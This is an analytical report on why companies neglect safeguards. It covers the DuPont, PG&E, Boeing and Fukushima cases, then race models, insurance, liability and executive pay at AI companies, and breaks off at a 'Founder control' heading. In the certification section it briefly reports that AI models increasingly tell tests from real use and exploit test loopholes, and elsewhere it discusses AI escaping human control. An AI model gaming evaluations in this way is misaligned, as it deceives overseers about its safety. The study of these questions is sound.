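Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100m. At that figure, buying an $18.8m incinerator benefited shareholders only if the chance of DuPont being caught and made to pay was above about 19%. If DuPont had faced the same bill immediately, the threshold would have been under 2%. The delay therefore mattered a great deal, but because of ordinary discounting, which would have affected even an owner who never meant to sell. Later claims change the result little, since another $1bn paid in 2025 would add only about $22m to the 1984 value.

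Nobody recorded how likely the executives thought they were to be caught. Shapira and Zingales think the executives' estimate was below 19%, and their best evidence comes from 1991, when the US Environmental Protection Agency let chemical companies report risks late without facing full penalties. The companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Evidently they had been withholding many reports, usually without being caught.

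They also argue that DuPont was caught only through a run of bad luck. Through a relative, a farming family whose cattle had died found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's own lawyer had written candid emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The winning lawyers then spent settlement money on a study of about 65,000 people, which linked PFOA to disease. If each of these events had an even chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

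This argument is weaker than it looks, because any sequence of events seems unlikely once every step is listed, and DuPont might have been caught in another way. The study also probably did more to increase what DuPont eventually paid than to expose it. Insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", so they can't have thought lawsuits very unlikely. It is plausible that polluting was profitable for shareholders, but this has not been proven.

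If rejecting the incinerator was profitable for DuPont, aligning managers more closely with owners would not have helped, because even a manager who held DuPont shares for life would have had the same reason to reject it. DuPont's managers did have short horizons. Most directors in 1984 belonged to a bonus plan tied to earnings, and 19 of the 29 had died or retired by 2003, when the press began to take an interest. But the underlying conflict was between the company and its neighbours, and the remedy would have been to make the company pay more, or sooner, as the Texas bonds did for drillers.

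DuPont's treatment of its workers also suggests that its response depended on who would be harmed. In 1981, after a rat study pointed to birth defects, the company monitored the babies of seven exposed workers. Two had eye and nostril defects, and DuPont moved its female workers out of the unit but did not warn people living nearby. Neighbours who fell ill had never heard of PFOA, so they could not have traced their illness to the plant as easily as a worker could.

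Some of the DuPont executives may have believed the risk was small. The memo on the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that long exposure to low levels was not a hazard, though it left out important findings. But in 1991 executives refused to pay for a health study and decided to "do the study after we are sued". When the company found PFOA above its safety guideline of 1 part per billion, it replaced the guideline with one of 150 parts per billion.

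The contract models treat the lag as outside the company's control, but DuPont helped lengthen its own. Shapira and Zingales therefore doubt that bigger fines would help much, because they would also give a company more reason to hide the evidence. They prefer rewards for whistleblowers and changes to the interest that courts add to damages. If interest ran from the date of the pollution at the company's discount rate, the company would not save money by delaying payment.

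### PG&E's worn hardware

PG&E's owners, by contrast, probably would have wanted the safeguard. The $13.5bn it expected to pay victims covered fires in 2015 and 2017 as well as the one in 2018. If a third of that, or $4.5bn, was for the 2018 fire, it was equivalent to about $2bn in 2001, discounted at 5% a year. Reducing the chance of such a fire by one percentage point would therefore have been worth about $20m to the company in 2001. PG&E would have had to climb many towers to find the bad hook, but $20m would have covered many such inspections.

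PG&E seems to have held no meeting like DuPont's. It broke its own policy of climbing towers with recurring problems by not sending anyone up this one. The Los Angeles Times reports that state investigators found visible wear on the tower's arms, and according to Claims Journal (2019), they concluded that the shortcomings there "were not isolated". The safeguard therefore lapsed through many small omissions, under supervisors whose bonuses depended partly on staying within the inspection budget. Prosecutors, quoted by KPBS, blamed a culture that put profits first and led "otherwise good people down an ultimately destructive path".

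PG&E was not short of cash. KQED reports that it paid nearly $5bn in dividends in the years before its worst fires, and that a federal judge asked why it had done so when it knew about its ageing lines. Utilities normally pay large dividends, so the payments alone are weak evidence of neglect, but they left the company with less money to compensate anyone it later harmed.

PG&E's need to stay in business also limited its punishment. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Approving Proposed Settlement Agreement with Modifications* set the penalties for the 2017 and 2018 fires at $2.137bn. Of this, $1.823bn was wildfire spending that the company could not recover from customers. Utility Dive reported that PG&E warned a $200m fine could endanger $9bn of financing it needed to leave bankruptcy, and that the commission permanently suspended the fine.

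This case fits the theory of short horizons better than DuPont's does, because the company lost far more than it saved. It also fits ignorance, because nobody climbed the tower and so nobody had to decide whether to leave a worn hook in place. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a supervisor who would be blamed for overspending has little reason to look for worn hooks.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

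Boeing's failures appeared much sooner. US regulators certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and two of the planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down until the pilots lost control. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes several safeguards that Boeing declined. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding a computed estimate of airspeed to check against the measured one, as Boeing had done on its 787. Managers refused because of the cost and because the addition might have led regulators to require simulator training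 for pilots.

Boeing had a strong reason to avoid that training, which was itself a safeguard. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1m a plane if regulators required the training. Southwest had 200 planes on firm order and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400m. Yet in a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds.

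In January 2020 Boeing expected the plane's grounding to cost it more than $18bn. Spending $400m makes sense if it lowers the chance of a loss that size by a little over 2 percentage points. Boeing's owners would probably have wanted the training if they had known about the test, though this is easier to see after the crashes than before.

The managers of Boeing's 737 MAX programme answered for schedule and cost. The programme's leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the plane's electronics to save money. After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. By the first crash, both Teal and the programme's general manager had moved to other jobs at Boeing. Boeing's proxy statements show that by 2018 the company-wide measures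 used to set executives' annual bonuses were cash flow, earnings per share and revenue. The chief executive lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62m in stock and pension benefits.

The committee's staff blame the crashes on a series of wrong technical assumptions, a lack of openness among Boeing's managers and very weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration. They mention Teal's award as one sign of schedule pressure, but do not conclude that these rewards caused the crashes. In March 2016 Teal approved a change that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. He later told the staff he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had struggled with it. Paying him differently would not have informed him of any of this, though it might have given him more reason to ask. The award rewarded speed, but it also gave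 him a stake in Boeing's later share price, so it may have led him to give more weight to the long term.

Competition explains at least as much. Airbus was selling a more efficient competing plane, the A320neo, and the staff attribute much of the pressure on cost and schedule to this rivalry. Boeing would have faced the same pressure if its owners had run it.

Some of the engineers also seem to have misjudged the danger in good faith. In 2016 one asked whether repeated activation of MCAS was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, unless a pilot fought the system and ended up with the plane badly out of trim, which is close to what happened. Other decisions are harder to excuse. At a 2013 meeting, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and training. In 2017 Boeing learned that an alert meant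 to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the planes. It planned to fix the alert in 2020, when it would launch another version of the plane, and did not tell the airlines about the problem until after the first crash.

One party's staff wrote the report, and they wanted tougher regulation. But they worked from about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews, and the emails and test results are hard to dispute. Their judgement of how much each cause mattered is more open to question.

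### Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa

Accident reports can rarely compare a company that lacked a safeguard with a similar one that had bought it, but Japan's 2011 tsunami allows that comparison. The wave that reached the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was roughly 14 to 15 metres high, and the four oldest reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. Water flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and faced a wave of about 13 metres, but it stood on ground nearly 15 metres above the sea and shut down safely.

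The companies had similar incentives when they chose those heights. Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which built Fukushima Daiichi, and Tohoku Electric, which built Onagawa, were both privately owned regional monopolies. They had the same national regulator and could charge customers for their costs plus a return. Bonuses probably do not explain the difference either, since large Japanese companies paid their executives mostly in fixed salaries.

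The two companies differed more in their judgement. Airi Ryu and Najmedin Meshkati, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2014, attribute Onagawa's survival to Tohoku Electric's safety culture, and in particular to Yanosuke Hirai, a senior figure who insisted on the higher site. Tsunamis had devastated the coast around Onagawa in 1896 and 1933. The recorded tsunamis on Fukushima's coast were milder, and TEPCO designed its plant for a wave of about 3 metres, based on a tsunami in 1960. It also lowered the site from a bluff about 30 metres high, partly to rest the reactors on solid rock, which protects against earthquakes, and partly to make pumping seawater cheaper. TEPCO's planners may have misjudged the tsunami risk in good faith.

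That defence was weaker by 2008, because TEPCO's own engineers had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. A sea wall would have cost tens of billions of yen, or hundreds of millions of dollars, and taken about four years. Instead of approving one, executives asked an engineering society to review the method behind the tsunami estimate. The company gave regulators the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake.

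Incentives probably mattered more at this stage. An earthquake in 2007 had shut TEPCO's largest nuclear plant and pushed the company into a loss. One manager told prosecutors that TEPCO feared it would have to close Fukushima Daiichi as well if it accepted the higher estimate. Tohoku Electric had not faced this problem because it settled the height of its site before it built the plant. A safeguard can be much harder to add later, even for a company that cares just as much about the future.

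A wall approved in mid-2008 would not have been ready in time, but waterproof doors or generators on higher ground might have been. At the Tokai nuclear plant, further south, the operator had recently raised the wall around its seawater pumps to about 6 metres. The wave there reached 5.4 metres, and the plant kept enough of its backup power to cool the reactor.

In 2012 a commission set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made. It blamed TEPCO for putting other priorities ahead of safety, and regulators for being too close to the industry. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, ruling that they could have waterproofed the buildings in time. A higher court reversed the order in 2025 because it did not think they could have foreseen such a large tsunami. Criminal courts acquitted three executives for similar reasons.

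Japanese law does not cap a nuclear operator's liability, but in practice the liability is limited by what the company can pay, and TEPCO could not pay the full cost of the Fukushima accident. The government took control of the company in 2012, and in 2016 it estimated the total cost at 21.5 trillion yen, much of which falls on taxpayers and electricity customers.

### What accident investigations leave out

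These investigations are most useful for showing how organisations fail to carry out safeguards. Managers rarely had to say that they were accepting a danger to save money. TEPCO sent its estimate out for review, Boeing scheduled a repair for three years later, and PG&E didn't send anyone up the tower. Important facts also didn't reach the people who made the decisions. The memo on DuPont's meeting omitted key findings, and Boeing's chief project engineer did not know about the simulator test. A survey of managers' intentions would miss most of these delays and omissions.

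However, investigators know the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were at the time. TEPCO's estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami stands out now because a wave of about that height arrived. In 2008 it was one disputed estimate, and most companies probably have on file alarming estimates of events that never happened.

Investigations are also a poor guide to causes, because they start from failures. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 plants pay managers for cutting costs and the other 200 do not, and that 1% of each group has a disaster. Investigators would find cost-cutting bonuses at eight of the ten plants that had disasters, even though the bonuses made no difference. They would also have to look at the 990 plants without disasters to learn whether the bonuses mattered.

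The same problem makes it hard to tell how often neglect goes unpunished. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it was a respected company that seemed unlikely to do serious harm. Their study shows that such a company can pollute for decades, but they do not claim to show how many do. When managers skip a safeguard and nothing goes wrong, no one investigates, and the experiments on rare losses suggest that colleagues may conclude the safeguard was unnecessary.

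Some of the evidence in these cases does not depend on a disaster having followed. The 11,000 late reports of chemical risks came from companies, most of which had not been caught. NBC Bay Area reported that after the fire, inspectors found 13 dangerously worn hanger plates, the parts that attach hooks to towers, on the same PG&E line. In 2016, two years before the first crash, Boeing surveyed the employees who certified its planes on the regulator's behalf. Of those who replied, 39% had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

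These figures suggest that neglect is much more common than disaster, but none of them comes from a random sample. A regulator could get a better estimate by closely inspecting randomly chosen towers, plants or chemical records, including those of companies with spotless histories. It could then compare the results with how each company paid its managers and how long those managers stayed.

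## How far the models apply to companies building advanced AI

AI companies may have the same problem as PG&E if the failures they should be preventing appear long after the decisions that allow them. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues write that private companies have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source". This is an inference from other industries rather than a finding about AI.

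The sentence relies on three sources: a textbook on environmental policy, a review of research on tobacco regulation, and a law paper on short-termism and the 2008 financial crisis. Pollution can take years to cause harm, but the harm also falls on outsiders, so pollution is a poor guide to the effect of delay alone. Bengio and colleagues' example involves no delay. Someone whose face appears in AI-generated intimate images suffers as soon as the images spread, and the company has little reason to prevent this because the victim is an outsider.

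The 2025 edition stated the gap in the evidence more openly. It listed a long lag as a separate reason for underinvestment but described the evidence as scarce. It also acknowledged a lack of direct studies on how competition affects safety investment in the AI market.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states more confidently that quarterly pressure on public companies leaves little room for safety work that takes months or years. That is plausible, but most of the private companies Graham and colleagues surveyed also said they might cut spending to meet a target, so a stock market listing may matter less than it seems.

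### How late the failures would be

Managers' short tenure matters only if failures are slow to appear. In the first worked example, a manager with a 10% yearly chance of leaving would still buy the safeguard if the failure were due within about 4.5 years.

In some scenarios, the greatest danger comes soon. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its main scenario, based largely on judgments by the AI Futures Project, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with three-quarters of the danger in the last three months. A chief executive with a 10% yearly chance of leaving would have an 85% chance of still being there at the end, so the prospect of leaving can't explain much neglect of safeguards on that timescale.

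A leader's horizon can be much shorter than their tenure, however. If a team leader's rewards depend on a launch in three months, a failure in 18 months is as easy to ignore as a fire was for a PG&E supervisor with a monthly budget. Safety research is especially easy to put off because much of its benefit comes later. In Gan's scenario, a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), finds that a regulator should usually have a company do relatively more of this research early, when it can protect against more of the remaining danger. A leader working towards the next launch would be tempted to leave more of it until later.

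Other failures could take much longer to appear. Bengio and colleagues point out that a few models now support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can affect all of them, and repairs after deployment disrupt users. Such a fault might do little harm until hospitals and banks had come to depend on the model. By then the managers who skipped a test could have left, and it would be hard to separate their mistakes from their successors'. Managers' short tenure could therefore explain a good deal of neglect in this case.

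### What a manager can lose

Deferred pay can reward a manager at an AI company for avoiding a catastrophe, but the manager can lose no more than that pay. Suppose a manager is due a $10m bonus in five years, and skipping a test adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cancel the bonus. Ignoring interest, skipping the test costs the manager $100,000 on average. If the disaster would do $100bn of harm, skipping the test costs society $1bn on average.

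A $100,000 penalty may still be enough if, as in the power-line example, the manager would only save some work by skipping the test. But a manager in a race for a very large market may have much more to gain. If an early launch would add $5m to the value of the manager's shares, the pay at risk would have to be at least $500m. Some founders have that much invested in their companies, but few managers do.

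Deferred pay also stops working for the most extreme failures. A manager would mind losing $10m in deferred pay after a serious accident, but that threat adds no incentive to prevent a failure that would kill them.

### Whether developers' own exposure is enough

Some people think developers need no further incentive to prevent the worst failures, because an AI system that escaped human control could kill its developers along with everyone else. On this view, a rational developer who understood the risk would be careful, so reckless developers are misjudging the danger, and better research would help more than fines or taxes. A related paper, *Against racing to AGI* by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that it is not in the interest of companies or countries to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive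 tasks. The paper argues that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and overlook the alternatives.

The point about exposure is a good objection to explanations based on tenure. A PG&E supervisor could retire and move away from the danger of the power lines, but an AI manager who plans to leave next year would still be exposed to a disaster that affects everyone, and so has a personal reason to prevent it.

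This reason may not be strong enough. Suppose skipping a safeguard would earn a company $2bn and add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If the company is worth $1tn to its owners, they expect to lose $1bn and gain $2bn, so they skip it. But if the catastrophe would cost the world $100tn, the expected loss to everyone is $100bn. The owners would also care about their own lives, but they might care much less about the lives of billions of strangers.

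Many serious failures, such as a large cyberattack or an engineered disease, could also do enormous harm without affecting the people who built the AI system involved. A company may expect a rival to take the same risk anyway, in which case its own restraint does little to protect it.

### Models in which competition is enough

Several economists have built models around that expectation. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for preventing a catastrophe.

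Dividing the same total resources among more firms makes the outcome more dangerous. Suppose each firm's chance of winning is proportional to its speed. A firm with no rivals can't improve its chance of winning by going faster. With two equal firms, going 1% faster raises a firm's chance of winning by about 0.5% of its previous level, and with five equal firms by about 0.8%. Firms with more rivals therefore have more reason to move resources from safety to speed.

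Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer below the critical size, because some of the money goes to safety, but makes AGI more dangerous above it.

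Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a starker result with two players deciding whether to deploy AGI first. The model's players are countries, but the same reasoning could apply to companies. Let π be the chance that AGI is safe, V its value to the winner, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

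- for deploying first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for waiting while the rival deploys, −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe costs a player the same whichever player deploys, so it doesn't affect the choice, and each player deploys whenever πV is greater than I. Suppose π is 80%, V is $400bn, D is $2tn and I is $100bn. A player who deploys first expects to lose $180bn, but one who waits expects to lose $400bn, so both rush to deploy. Tan calls the values of V at which players deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". Here they run from $125bn to $625bn. If D were $10tn, the upper limit would rise to $2,625bn but the lower limit would stay at $125bn, so a worse catastrophe would not deter either player.

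The result depends on the rival deploying just as dangerously if the first player waits. In the example, the first player would wait if doing so raised the chance of a safe outcome from 80% to more than 91%. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides hold back when the harm from unsafe AGI outweighs the advantage of being first, but argues that it describes the choice before a race begins. Once a race has begun, concern about safety can even make a player hurry. In the example, a player who thought the rival's AGI had only a 70% chance of being safe would place $200bn more value on getting there first.

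Gan's model of three AI companies separates the risk added by the contest to be first from the risk added by each company's ability to ignore the danger it creates for the others. The companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on how much computing power each devotes to making AI more capable, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap between the two probabilities. Removing it second closes less of the gap, and its average share over the two orders is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, that average is 44%. These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts.

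### Where managers could enter

None of these mechanisms involves managers' horizons. The models treat each firm, country or AI company as a single decision-maker, with no hired manager who might leave. Tan says the cancellation result holds however patient the players are. The models therefore show that competition could produce weak safety even without short horizons, but not that horizons are unimportant in practice.

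In Gan's calculation, a month's delay reduces the prize's value to each of the three companies by 0.25% because of ordinary discounting. A company that slows down alone removes only a third of the danger (the monthly risk added up over the whole period) that all three would remove together. It therefore slows down only if a month's delay by all three would reduce total danger by at least 0.75 percentage points. In Gan's scenario, such a delay would reduce it by 8.3 points, so companies should slow down unless something else makes them hurry. Gan attributes the remaining pressure to hurry to the contest, and sets the contest's strength so that companies choose the speed the scenario assumes.

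If the manager running each company has a 10% chance of leaving each year and gets nothing from the prize after leaving, that chance adds about 0.88% to the monthly loss from delay. Multiplying by three gives 2.6 points, almost a third of the 8.3. A yearly departure rate of about 26% would account for all 8.3 points without any contest.

These are upper estimates, because managers often keep shares when they leave and would still lose money in a catastrophe. But they show that short horizons and competition could be hard to tell apart, since a manager might rush because a rival is close behind or because the reward may arrive after the manager has left.

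### A test by speed of failure

If short horizons matter, we would expect AI companies to protect themselves better against failures that quickly become visible than against later failures with the same expected cost. With the 10% departure rate, a safeguard that saves $20m on average is worth $19.2m to the manager if the failure would appear in three months, and $9.3m if it would appear in five years. The same safeguard is worth $19.8m and $15.7m to an owner who stays. The manager would pay about half as much to prevent the late failure as the early one, while the owner would pay about four-fifths as much.

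A fair test of the effect of delay should compare failures that harm the same people. For example, researchers could compare a coding assistant that deletes a customer's files today with one that leaves a security hole in the customer's software for a thief to find in three years. The customer bears the loss in both cases. Comparing a chatbot that insults customers with a model that helps someone build a weapon would mix up the effect of delay with the effect of harming outsiders. Researchers would also have to allow for how hard each fault is to find and fix.

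Even a clear difference would not prove that managers' horizons were the cause, since other causes would produce one too. Researchers could learn more by studying what makes the difference grow or shrink.

| Possible cause | Weaker protection against late failures? | What should change the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' short horizons | Yes | Bonus dates, share sales and departures |
| Ordinary discounting | Yes, but usually less | The company's cost of capital |
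| Harm to outsiders | Not if the same people are harmed | Little, since stricter liability should improve protection against both |
| Competition | Yes, if the failure would come after the race is decided | Rivals' progress |
| Disagreement about risk | Only if people disagree more about late failures | New evidence about the risk |

AI companies may also do too little to prevent failures that appear quickly. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models competing businesses that buy access to one company's AI model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The model covers ordinary errors but not catastrophes. Competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits, but the AI company may spend too little because the businesses keep part of the benefit of its spending. An AI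 company could therefore neglect both quick and late failures for reasons unrelated to delay, so researchers should compare the two rather than study late failures alone.

Laboratory races could test the effect of delay more easily. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe choices earn players more right away and move them ahead faster, but raise their own risk of a setback if they win or tie. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game to study AI models. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, the race lasts nine rounds on average, and bad luck afterwards can wipe out everything the player has earned. The experiment varies that risk. To study delay, researchers could keep the total risk the same and compare setbacks that strike after each round with setbacks that strike only at the end. Only the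 players' own earnings are at stake, so harm to outsiders could not explain the result. But the result would be weak evidence about delays of years, because the game lasts only minutes.

### Insurance

Insurance could make companies pay now for the risk of a distant loss, as the bonds for Texas oil wells did. If a company has a 1% yearly chance of causing $20bn of insured damage, a fair premium is $200m a year, and a safeguard that halved the chance would cut the premium by $100m.

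Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies this argument to AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer but did not fund the research. Trout gives managers' short tenure and focus on quarterly results as one general reason for using insurance, but does not list this among the main problems in the AI industry. The problems Trout lists include the race for market share, overconfidence, the damage one company's accident could do to the whole industry's reputation, and rivals' ability to benefit from safety research without paying for it.

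Existing insurance policies probably cover most small accidents, but they almost always exclude catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout estimates that even a specially written policy could in practice cover one company for only about $20bn. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that themselves, but in 2025 most AI start-ups could not. Some start-ups have since grown so quickly that a list of those unable to pay would soon be out of date. Insurance should do most to correct the incentives created by limited liability at small developers, as the bonds did with small drillers. At the largest companies, it would have to work mainly by charging careless companies higher premiums.

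Insurers have short horizons too. When harm takes decades to appear, as it did with asbestos, a careless company may have closed before its premiums can rise. An underwriter can also win business now by charging too little and leave the losses to a successor. Many policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so the insurer has little reason to care about harm that appears later. Older policies often covered any incident during the policy period, even if the claim came decades afterwards. This gave insurers a longer horizon but made the policies very hard to price. Insurance therefore looks best suited to failures that soon follow a lapse in care, which are also the ones where managers' tenure matters least.

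European regulators require insurers to hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. This limits how much risk insurers can take, but it probably helps more with sudden disasters than with claims that build up slowly.

Trout recommends requiring the major developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a single insurer that they own together. Each would then have a financial reason to check that the others were careful. The insurer could also impose the same rules on all its members, which should work better than restraint by one company, because in Gan's model rivals slow down only partly when one company slows down alone. It would still have little influence over developers in countries that don't require the insurance.

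Insurers can also save money by helping a company avoid blame instead of preventing harm. Trout cites evidence from cyber insurance that lawyers hired by insurers have buried damaging information. Insurers would gain less from this if clear rules made companies pay regardless of fault.

No private insurer can pay for human extinction, but Trout has suggested that governments could charge developers a premium for risks too large to insure. The premium would in effect be a tax on dangerous development, paid before anything went wrong.

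### Liability before harm occurs

Tan argues that the threat of liability can deter unsafe deployment even if nobody could collect damages after the worst outcome, because a company cannot know beforehand whether a failure would be survivable. In Tan's model, the liability would have to equal the combined loss to both players, or $4tn in the earlier example. US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1tn, so limited liability would greatly weaken the threat.

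A more practical version would fine a company for deploying a system without an approved safety certificate, whether or not harm followed. The company would pay at once, so no one could escape the penalty through a short tenure or a later bankruptcy. The fine could also be much smaller because it would not depend on a rare disaster. If deploying early is worth $1bn, a fine slightly above $1bn is enough when it is certain to be collected, but a fine collected only after a disaster with a 1% chance would have to exceed $100bn.

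It is hard to decide what deserves a certificate. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A company might then do only the work needed to pass, much as the worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model neglects the machine.

Certification alone would also leave companies racing. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, such an accord can reduce danger by increasing safety work, but each company still gains just as much from going faster. Even if every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

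Tan also proposes sharing the prize, so that coming second is less damaging. In the earlier example, Tan's formulas imply that guaranteeing the loser about 44% of the prize would remove the range of values in which both players deploy at an expected loss. This addresses competition, but it would not change the incentives of a manager who expects to leave before a failure appears.

### Recording safety debt

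Software engineers use "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now and make later work harder. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) applies the idea to AI by matching safety practices to the kinds of debt they reduce. For example, logs and audits reduce the debt from missing documentation. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to check that a system behaves correctly, reduces the debt from missing tests.

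A company could use such categories to keep a register of the safety work it has postponed and the manager responsible for each item, much as a utility lists overdue inspections. When a manager left, the successor would know which tests were missing, and the board could see whether the list had grown. Deferred pay would also work better, because the company could trace a delayed failure to the person who postponed the work.

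A register makes neglect visible but doesn't penalize it, and it can't include dangers nobody has thought of. Companies may also be reluctant to keep an honest register because it could be used against them in court, as the emails of DuPont's lawyer were. An insurer could help by charging more for overdue items and refusing to pay for failures linked to work the company had left off the register. The company would then have a reason to record all its outstanding work and to finish it on time.

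## What has been observed at AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. It first had to publish how it pays its leaders and who controls the company, so outsiders can now check whether those leaders have short-term incentives. Much less is public about OpenAI, which was still preparing its own listing that autumn.

### Leaders who keep their shares

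Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds between 231m and 244m shares, about 1.4% to 1.5% of the company, according to *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026). At the offer price of $83, 240m shares were worth about $20bn. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, each had a salary of $654,167 in 2025, and this rose to $1.4m in July 2026. During 2026 the company also granted each of them about 1.4m options and 2.9m stock units. The units turn into shares in quarterly instalments over several years, as long as the two stay at the company.

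The manager in the first worked example lost the whole stake on leaving, but an Anthropic founder would lose less than 2% of theirs if the 2026 awards are all they would forfeit. If so, short tenure can't explain much neglect at the top of Anthropic. The founders could still shorten their horizons by selling shares or giving them away. All seven have pledged 80% of their stock to charity, though the pledges are not legally binding.

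Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*, reports that some of the 2026 awards depend on staying at the company and others on the company's stock market listing. These terms make a leader wait for the reward but, unlike the bonuses in the contract models, do not cancel it if a failure appears. A failure would cost the founders money mainly by lowering the share price.

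That penalty is large, but it is capped at the company's value, which was about $1.1tn at $83 a share. The owners could lose no more than that, even in a disaster that did ten times as much harm. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). For the founders, externalities and limited liability look like bigger problems than a short horizon.

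Elon Musk's pay shows that a very long horizon does not necessarily reward safeguards. SpaceX, which bought Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, gave him 1.3bn restricted shares in two awards in the months before it listed in June. Gerut reports that both awards depend on the company's market value, and that one also requires a human colony on Mars and the other requires data centres in space. Musk may have to wait decades for the Mars award, but none of these conditions rewards him for preventing an AI failure.

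Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, officially earned $10.9m in 2025, most of it spent on personal security. Stanciuc notes that the figure was $213.9m when changes in the value of unvested stock are included. Pichai's main reward therefore also depends on the share price, so it encourages safeguards only to the extent that investors can see them or shareholders would bear the loss from a failure.

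### When staff can sell

People well below the founders make many decisions about testing. Fortune (2026) reported base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers at Anthropic, but their shares may matter more to them. On the first day of trading, directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former staff and consultants, could sell up to 315m shares. Those shares were worth about $26bn at the offer price, or roughly $5m for each of Anthropic's 5,000 current employees if they had held all of them.

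MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the dates on which more shares become free to sell.

| Date | Shares newly free to sell | Value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 315m | $26bn |
| 15 December 2026 | 303m | $25bn |
| 5 January 2027 | 303m | $25bn |
| 19 January 2027 | 353m | $29bn |
| 2 February 2027 | 353m | $29bn |
| After the annual results | 1.7bn | $141bn |

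The later releases include shares held by business partners such as Amazon and Google, so only some of the released shares belong to staff. Still, many employees will be able to sell a large part of their holdings within months, and their time horizons may be much shorter than the founders'.

Staff at AI companies could often sell shares before their company went public. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6bn of shares to investors. Two months later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped a rule that made new staff wait six months before any of their shares vested. AI companies were competing fiercely for researchers at the time, and this competition may have shortened time horizons. That makes it harder to treat competition and short time horizons as separate causes of underinvestment in safeguards.

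Anthropic's share release dates offer a way to test whether short time horizons affect safety work. Edmans and colleagues found that a company's investment slows when its chief executive's shares are about to vest, so Anthropic's staff may postpone more safety work just before a release. The four releases from December to February are the most useful because their dates do not depend on the company's results. Later releases follow earnings reports, when managers may be under pressure for other reasons. However, outsiders cannot see when Anthropic postpones a safety test.

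### Founder control

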